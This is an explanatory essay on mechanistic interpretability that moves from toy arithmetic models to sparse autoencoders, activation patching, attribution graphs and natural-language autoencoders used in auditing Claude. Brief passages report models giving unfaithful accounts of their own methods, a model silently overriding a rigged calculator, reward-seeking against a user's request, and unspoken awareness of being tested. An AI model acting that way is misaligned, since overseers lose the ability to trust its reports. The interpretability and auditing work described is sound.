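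The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such entries are useful because a simple neuron can't recognise a total in one step. It adds a contribution from each number and fires when the result is above zero. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two pairs contain the same four contributions. A network therefore needs an intermediate step before it can have a feature for "the total is 5".

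The toy modular-addition network offers a useful intuition about combining partial evidence, although assuming that Claude runs the same algorithm would not lead a researcher to its method for adding 36 and 59. In Claude, a rough estimate leaves several candidates and the last digit picks one, much as a second frequency in the toy network distinguishes between answers that the first cannot.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the circuit they traced for that answer used the same parallel paths as before. A modular-addition network can't describe its own method, so someone replicating the toy result never has to decide whether to believe such a description.

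Claude also uses the 6-and-9 feature in many contexts that aren't written as sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature is active where an interval of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so should end at minute 45. It also helps predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal for which the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A researcher who tested the feature only on arithmetic problems would label it correctly but miss most of its uses.

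The skill of reading grid plots carries over from the toy model to all four of these studies, which plot neurons or features in the kind of grid that Balcells found hardest to grasp. Diagonal stripes show a response to the total, and horizontal or vertical stripes show a response to one of the numbers. A learner who can recognize these patterns can read the main evidence in each study.

### Long sums and carrying

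A learner who had started with another toy model would have expected something different. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add long numbers digit by digit. The model split the work into parallel streams, one for each digit. Which toy is more relevant to a language model depends partly on how the language model splits numbers into tokens. Llama3.1-8B represents each whole number up to 999 as a single token, while Gemma-2-9B uses a separate token for each digit.

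Neither toy prepares a learner for the way larger models seem to carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums, each with three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to get the carry. The quantity is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column itself adds up to 5, which gives the correct digit, 6.

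If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, it will make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number, because reading 0.99 as 1.01 makes the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found errors concentrated near these thresholds. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) offers a simple account of how such errors accumulate. If a model gets each difficult carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly i correct carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. With p = 5%, it would get through ten difficult carries about 60% of the time. This account fits some language models well and others less well.

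When Qwen3-4B gets a digit wrong by one, its procedure may be right and its estimate slightly off. A learner used to exact algorithms might look for a missing rule instead.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The superposition model has had more influence on method than any other toy. If language models also store sparse features as overlapping directions, researchers should be able to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed for any input. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting an activation x as

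x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and hᵢ, which is zero or positive, is how strongly it's active. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. In effect, the method is meant to reverse the toy model by recovering the original list from the compressed vector. Sparsity is an assumption as well as a technique. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that researchers want only a few active entries because they think the result will be easier to interpret.

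Research on this approach did not progress steadily from small models to large ones. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers first tried it on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting them to be easier than language models. These networks proved harder than expected, so the team moved on to language models. It published results on a one-layer transformer in 2023, then applied the method to an eight-layer model and to models with billions of parameters. Later in 2024, after a large engineering effort, Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model.

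The early work also raised a doubt that remains. Many features of the digit networks made sense, but the researchers saw no clear sign that these features were the network's "true features" and not just clusters of similar images. They had hoped that the reconstruction error would stop falling sharply once the dictionary was large enough, which would have suggested a definite number of features, but it didn't. Anthropic reported the same uncertainty about language models. A learner used to the five-feature toy could easily assume that a large model also has a definite list of features.

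The toy model also leads people to think of each feature as a single direction. The number helix is a counterexample because it spreads one property over several dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark count it as evidence against the strongest form of that idea. A dictionary of single directions can still describe a helix, but only by dividing it into pieces, such as "ends in 6" and "near 36".

By 2025, researchers could learn a good deal about a production model from dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to reproduce what Claude's MLPs compute. With it, they found steps they hadn't thought to look for. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that would end in that word. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they investigated. A trained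 person could often see the main mechanism in one of their diagrams within ten minutes.

But they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of what was happening. Their method takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. It also needs error terms to cover the gap between the dictionary's output and the model's. They expect other methods to replace it. A sceptic in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had already objected that such work failed to explain much of a model's performance, even after encouraging results from dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

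When researchers can already state a hypothesis, other tools may work better than a sparse autoencoder. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 neurons without one, by searching for directions that changed the answer when patched. Toy models of superposition revealed a real obstacle, but sparse autoencoders, the method they inspired, overcome only part of it. A learner should treat dictionary features as useful guesses about what a model represents.

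### Feature absorption, or why researchers still build toys

When sparse autoencoders failed in puzzling ways on language models, researchers went back to toy models to find out why. The best example is *feature absorption*, where an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary may seem to mean "starts with S" and respond to most such words, yet ignore "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces the problem to the sparsity penalty.

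Suppose a model has a direction p for "starts with S" and a direction c for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "snake" produces p. The word "short" always produces both, p + c. Two dictionaries can then reconstruct "short" perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active entries for "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | p at strength 1, c at strength 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbing | (p + c)/√2 at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

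Training favours the absorbing dictionary because it has the lower loss. Its entry for p still activates on "snake", but not when c is present. In those cases, the merged entry represents "starts with S" instead.

The trick works only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If c sometimes appeared alone, the merged entry would wrongly add p and make the reconstruction less accurate. The researchers confirmed this in a toy model with four features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. A sparse autoencoder with four entries recovered all the features perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one.

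This could be serious in practice. A dictionary entry used to detect deceptive statements might miss one kind of deception because another entry had absorbed it. The examples that activated the entry would all look right, so checking them wouldn't reveal the gap.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a remedy on a larger toy model with parent and child features. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the feature "starts with S". For the input "short", its squared error is 2 if the feature is inactive and 1 if it is active, so training favors activating it. In the toy model, the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed parents with children.

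The remedy can cause another problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses a toy model with one parent feature, active on 25% of inputs, and three children. Each child is active 15% of the time when the parent is, and never otherwise. Suppose the inner dictionary has a single entry, which responds at a fixed strength to the parent. If the entry points exactly at the parent, its average squared error on inputs where the parent is active is 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. If the entry also includes 15% of each child, the error falls to 3 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38. A small dictionary can therefore reduce its error by mixing the children into the parent's entry. The researchers started training from the correct solution to see how far different weightings of the inner and outer dictionaries would move the dictionaries away from it.

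Anyone who has replicated the superposition model has practised most of what these studies require. The main change is that the features are no longer independent. A learner would know to change this if they remembered that independence was an assumption of the original toy model, not a fact about features. These toy models show that a hierarchy of features is enough to cause absorption, but not how often absorption happens in a large model, where nobody knows the true hierarchy.

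### The expectation of a complete explanation

Critics of toy training worry about what it teaches people to accept as an explanation. In modular addition, whatever the algorithm didn't explain was mostly noise, and a learner could reasonably expect the same elsewhere.

The part of a model that an explanation leaves out often contains more of the mechanism in a large model than in a toy model. When Feucht and colleagues kept the 28 neurons they had identified in one layer's MLP and switched off the rest of that MLP, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers had missed some neurons with longer periods. The wave formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the neurons' real values.

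Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, one path leads from his name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. They call complexity their most consistent finding and warn that their diagrams greatly simplify what the model does.

Small networks can be messy too. Anthropic knew of no mechanistic account of how even a simple digit classifier with one hidden layer works. Some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition use a method nicknamed the Pizza algorithm instead of the better-known Clock algorithm. Someone who replicates only the best-known network will think toy models are cleaner than they are. Training several versions with different settings is an easy way to correct this.

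Defenders of toy models reply that people need to see a complete explanation at least once to know what one involves. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set a standard that requires researchers to verify both the algorithm and the circuit that implements it, including rare cases, until no known failures remain. They met it with a small transformer that adds long numbers.

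A researcher who has completely verified an explanation of a toy model should be quicker to ask what a partial explanation lacks, provided they don't expect to close every gap. For example, the 96% reported by Nikankin and colleagues is an average over problems the model solved, so it leaves out the ones it got wrong. It is also not yet known how Claude recognises that a journal citation calls for addition.

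The reply makes a convincing case for having a standard, but a weaker one for replicating many clean results, since a learner can absorb the standard from a single example. The evidence for the objection also comes from models, though the objection is about researchers. No published study seems to have tested whether researchers who start on toy models accept tidy explanations more readily than those who start on larger ones.

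## Experiments on model internals: from clean tasks to messy behaviour

Researchers usually test whether part of a model matters for a behaviour by changing that part and checking how the behaviour changes. Someone replicating the modular-addition study does this by deleting frequencies and neurons. On language models, activation patching is more common. Learners can practise it on small models, and researchers have used it on models hundreds of times larger. The procedure is the same on a large model, but designing a fair experiment and interpreting the result correctly are both harder.

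### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model retrieves the location of a landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a procedure like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in the city of" (the corrupted one).
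2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP at one token, with the saved version.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

The score that a model gives a possible next token is called its logit. A convenient measure here is the logit difference, which is Rome's logit minus Paris's. To make experiments comparable, researchers rescale it:

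recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this one activation moved the logit difference halfway from its corrupted value to its clean value. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a very similar formula, notes that values outside this range are possible. For example, a patch that raised the difference to 5 would have a recovery of 1.17.

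The recovery figure can be misleading. Suppose a patch only damages the model, so that it no longer favours either city. The logit difference is then 0 and the recovery is 2/6, or 0.33, even though the activation carried no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately. If the logit for Paris has fallen and the logit for Rome hasn't risen, damage is the likelier explanation.

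The choice of measure also affects which components look important. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a plot of probabilities exaggerates the effects of some components and hides those of others. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

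A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that process the landmark, but misses those that indicate the next word should be a city, because they do the same thing in both runs.

### Which way to copy

A researcher can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying clean activations shows whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted ones shows whether the model needs the originals. The two experiments can give opposite results:

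| How the answer depends on components A and B | Copy one clean activation into the corrupted run | Copy one corrupted activation into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | A or B alone has no effect | A or B alone has an effect |
| Either one is enough | A or B alone has an effect | A or B alone has no effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize". A researcher who stopped there would report a one-neuron circuit. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run would also reveal the head.

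### What makes toy tasks easy

The modular-addition network is nearly ideal for patching. The sums 70 + 50 and 70 + 51 differ only in the token at one position, and each answer is a single token. The network has four heads and one MLP, each with an output at three positions, so there are only 15 component outputs to patch.

GPT-2 Small is almost as convenient on the right task. In indirect object identification, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer and leaves every other token the same.

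Most behaviour that worries people doesn't come in such pairs. If a model flatters a user over three paragraphs, the researcher has to decide what a matching prompt without flattery would be, and the flattery isn't in any single token. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts patching to reward models, which give each whole answer a single score. Their training examples already pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. But the two answers often differ in length, so the software copies activations only over the positions they share. Even at those positions, the tenth word of one answer may have nothing to do with the tenth word of the other.

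### The same circuit in larger models

When the task is simple, circuits from small models often reappear in larger ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the John-and-Mary task, every model with at least 160 million parameters used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

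The details varied with model size and over training. Larger models generally used larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components. During training, individual heads stopped performing a function and others took over, while the algorithm stayed the same. Heads that lower the logits of names that have already appeared had hurt performance in GPT-2 Small but helped in Pythia.

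A learner who has studied the GPT-2 circuit can therefore make a good guess at the steps in another model, but has to find the heads again and measure whether each one helps or hurts. However, Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute.

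### The Chinchilla test

The most direct early test of whether the techniques scale came from Google DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and ended each prompt with an open bracket so that the next token would be a letter. The full model scored 68%, but a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so the researchers couldn't work out the circuit on the smaller version first.

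They still kept the problem as close to a toy task as they could. They used six topics on which the model did well and studied how it turns the correct answer into the matching letter, leaving aside how it finds that answer.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate in one run how much each head and MLP directly adds to the correct letter's logit. Out of 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of those 45 from one question into another with a different answer, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer.

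Attention patterns showed that one group of these heads, which the researchers named "correct letter" heads, attends to the letter of the right answer and copies it to the output. Someone familiar with induction heads might instead expect the model to attend to the text of the right answer and pick up a letter stored there. The researchers considered this mechanism and ruled it out because the heads attend to the letters themselves.

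Working out how these heads recognise the right letter was harder. The researchers compressed the matching step to three dimensions without loss, and proposed that these dimensions encode position in a list (first item, second item and so on). This explanation fitted the original questions well, but changing the labels showed that it was only partly true. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

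Some measurements also conflicted. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They called their results relatively noisy and at times contradictory.

The techniques for finding the components were the ones that beginners practise on small models, with little change. Practising on toy models prepares learners less well for identifying what a component represents. A learner can check a formula for modular addition against every input, but in Chinchilla the researchers had to think of new inputs on which their explanation might fail.

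### Self-repair

One possible cause of conflicting measurements is self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. For every layer, they measured how much it directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt. In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, since disabling a layer may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

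The later layers were compensating. When the researchers disabled attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher disables it, later layers restore 2.1, so the logit falls by only 0.9. A ranking based on that fall would put this layer below one that adds 1 and has no backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, across model sizes and families, though it was never complete.

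How surprising this is depends on what a learner has replicated. Deleting the key directions from the modular-addition network made it worse than random guessing, so a learner who has replicated only that result could easily take a small effect as proof that a component doesn't matter. Replicating GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task is better preparation because that circuit has backup heads. Anyone who has seen one take over for a disabled head will know to compare a component's direct contribution with the effect of disabling it.

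### The cost of patching everything

Patching the residual stream at every layer and token of a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small takes 12 × 15 = 180 patches. For an 80-layer model and a 10,000-token transcript, it takes 80 × 10,000 = 800,000. Patching every head and MLP separately in a model like Chinchilla would take 65 times as many, or 52 million.

Each run also takes more computation. Chinchilla has over 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, and the transcript is over 600 times as long as the short prompt. If the computation per run grows in proportion to both, the 800,000 patches need more than a billion times as much computation as the 180.

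One way to reduce this, which Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, is to start with whole layers and move to heads or neurons only where a layer shows an effect. Another is to estimate the effects of many patches at once, by multiplying the change in each activation by the sensitivity of the output to that activation. Tigges and colleagues used a refined version of this estimate because ordinary patching was too slow, although they consider ordinary patching more accurate. They then used a more exact method to check the types of head they had found. A learner who can patch everything in a small model doesn't need such estimates, but can compare them with the patching results to learn when they go wrong.

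### Reasoning models

Standard patching examines one pass through the model. A reasoning model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass depends on what it has already written. It usually picks its tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt soon diverge and can no longer be compared token by token. If the model uses tools, for example to search the web or edit a file, the researcher has to reproduce the tool's reply in every rerun, or differences between the replies will get mixed up with the effect of the patch.

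Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore worked with sentences. They studied a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers on ten difficult maths problems. Its responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They measured the importance of a sentence as follows:

1. Cut the response off just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
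3. Cut the response off just after the original sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets. The more they differ, the more the sentence mattered.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by allowing four binary digits for each of the five sixes, which gives 20. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal instead. This led to the correct answer, which is 19 because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. Resampling showed that sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

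Across the problems, resampling rated sentences that make plans or express doubt as most important, whereas the older method rated calculations highest. Choosing between probabilities and logit differences poses the same difficulty, because a measure that looks reasonable can lead researchers to the wrong part of the process.

Bogdan and colleagues also intervened on the model's internals by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. Like an ablation, this may put the model in a state it would never normally reach, so they compared the results with those from resampling. The correlation averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They regard this as substantial because the methods measure partly different things, but it is too weak for one method to substitute for the other.

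Resampling requires only the ability to restart the model's reasoning from a chosen point, not access to activations. But it takes a lot of compute. Resampling every sentence of an average response 100 times would require 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens. It also has a version of the self-repair problem, because a model that loses one sentence may reach the same idea in another way. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer, which is one reason to keep studying activations.

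### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues' account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features combine to produce one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one. They first train a sparse substitute for the model's MLPs. For a particular prompt, they then draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of an arrow is

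activity of the source feature × weight connecting it to the target.

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

For example, an 18-layer test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led through features for the word's first letter to a feature for writing "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention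 patterns.

A graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original model. On its own, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. Adding error terms for each prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. The researchers therefore strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

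A researcher trained on toy models should recognise this step, because an attribution graph, like the waves in the modular-addition network, suggests a mechanism that researchers still have to test. Learners can now practise this themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the tools for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

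### Descriptions of activations in words

Someone still has to label the features in an attribution graph. Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation directly in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build them from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖². This resembles the toy model of superposition, except that the compressed form is text.

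The researchers measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code, so a high score doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean. To check for this, the researchers shuffled, paraphrased and translated the descriptions before turning them back into activations. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

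Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

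The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur at several tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and analyse only parts of them.

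The descriptions also don't show how a model computed something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its main criticism. It also recalls that any feature label that performs well may fail when the data change. The "position in a list" label for Chinchilla's heads failed in this way when the researchers changed the letters.

### Controls that these methods still need

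The newest methods save researchers much of the work of forming a hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it. On the couplet Lindsey and colleagues studied, the descriptions again suggested that Claude planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description around a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With this steering, Claude ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright, as in ordinary patching, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

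The edited description in this experiment contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Adding a random vector had a smaller effect, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the change. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

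In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A second method, an attribution graph, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question.

A different kind of control checks for false alarms. The researchers wanted to know how often Claude represents a situation as a test without writing this down. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, this rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of ordinary responses, so its results on evaluations would be hard to interpret without a comparison. When the researchers tried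 the rule on 50 real coding sessions, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing.

Asking the model directly is the control that researchers are least likely to learn from toy work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tasks they use to track the quality of their descriptions, so success on those tasks doesn't show that the method is needed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this comparison. In one test, identifying an essay writer's native language, it asks Qwen3-8B directly in 32 different phrasings, which makes the baseline less likely to fail because of one badly worded prompt.

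## Engineering and tooling: what a notebook on one GPU does not teach

Activation patching and attribution graphs require a running model whose activations the researcher can read. A few lines in a notebook are enough to set this up for a toy model, but doing so for a frontier-scale model can be full-time work for software engineers. Beginners rarely see this work because the papers they replicate needed so little of it. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives the 2021 framework paper and the superposition paper as examples of research that required relatively little engineering.

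### Memory and storage

Large models usually store each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, the sizes compare as follows:

| | Modular-addition transformer | GPT-2 Small | Typical 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Under 0.5 MB | 250 MB | 140 GB |
| Numbers in one residual-stream vector | 128 | 768 | 8,192 |
| Size of that vector | 256 bytes | 1.5 KB | 16 KB |
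| One layer's vectors for a million tokens | 0.26 GB | 1.5 GB | 16 GB |

The first two models fit easily in a laptop's memory. A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB, so the third needs at least two of them for its weights alone.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more than a million tokens. At 16 KB per token, one layer's activations for 100 billion tokens take up about 1.6 petabytes, enough to fill 1,600 one-terabyte laptop drives. An autoencoder with a million features also has about 16 billion parameters, more than many language models have. Each feature needs one direction for reading activations and another for writing them, and each direction has 8,192 numbers.

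Researchers can save every activation in a toy model, but this soon becomes impractical in larger ones. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, the residual stream for one 10,000-token transcript takes up 13 GB, and a thousand such transcripts take up 13 TB. A researcher has to choose which layers and tokens to save before running the model, which requires some idea of where the answer will be.

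For some methods, the number of learned parameters also grows faster than the model's width. A lens translates an activation from a middle layer into a guess about the next token. Trained lenses first multiply the activation by a learned square matrix, which has 590,000 entries per layer for GPT-2 Small but 67 million for a model of width 8,192. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that earlier researchers had applied trained lenses only to models with up to 20 billion parameters. Part of their solution is to replace the square matrix with the product of two thin ones. If the first has 64 columns and the second has 64 rows, the pair needs 2 × 8,192 × 64 ≈ 1 million entries. This is 98.4% fewer, which matches the largest saving they report. Someone who has replicated the modular-addition study will recognise the idea, because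 that study also has a large matrix that needs only ten directions.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Activations from the same document resemble one another, so engineers shuffle them before training an autoencoder to stop it from learning patterns that depend on their order. The toy model of superposition trains on randomly generated inputs, so it needs no shuffling. When Anthropic's data fit on one GPU, shuffling was trivial.

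As the data grew, the team first chose a method that was quick to write, in which each of many jobs read the entire dataset to pick out its own share of the output. This took hours and later days. By the 2023 work on a one-layer transformer, the team had 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB.

Its replacement passes over the data several times. Suppose each job can hold 100 GB in memory:

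1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it, and split it into a hundred files of 1 GB.
2. The first file from every job goes into the first pile, the second into the second pile, and so on. This makes a hundred piles of 1 TB, already in their final order but not yet shuffled inside.
3. A pile of 1 TB is still too big for memory, so ten jobs repeat the procedure on each one, making piles of 10 GB.
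4. Each of these fits in memory, and one job shuffles it and writes it out.

This reads the dataset three times, or 300 TB in total. With the old method, a thousand jobs would each read all 100 TB, or 100,000 TB in total. The 1.6 petabytes from the larger model would need a fourth pass.

Anthropic's engineers extended a method from another company's blog post, and Anthropic describes the problem as neither novel nor cutting-edge. The engineers needed to judge when a quick solution had become too slow. They also avoided building infrastructure too early, because many research ideas fail. A toy replication gives little practice in deciding when to build infrastructure, since even inefficient code finishes in minutes.

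### Finding examples for millions of features

Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at text that activates it. With a few hundred features, a learner can calculate every activation and sort the results. Anthropic wanted examples for millions of features from a dataset of 100 million tokens. Ten million features would give a thousand trillion feature-token pairs.

The team split both the tokens and the features into slices. For each feature, a job kept the strongest activations in its slice of the text, along with a random sample of weaker ones. A second set of jobs merged these lists. This keeps all of a feature's top 20 tokens, because each must also be in the top 20 of its own slice. With a thousand slices, the merging job compares 20,000 candidates instead of 100 million tokens.

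Readers also need to see how strongly the feature responds to the words around each example. This was awkward because the chosen examples were scattered across the dataset, so a job responsible for certain features had to fetch small pieces of data from all over it. The engineers added a pass in which each job read one slice of the dataset and sorted the required activations into files, one for each group of features. The next jobs could then read only the files they needed.

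In both of Anthropic's examples, the arithmetic is simple and moving the data is the hard part. A learner who can write a correct sparse autoencoder may never have had to think about the order in which a program reads data from disk.

### What changed after 2024

For its first Gemma Scope release, a set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 22.5 petabytes of activations. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, reports about 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters in total.

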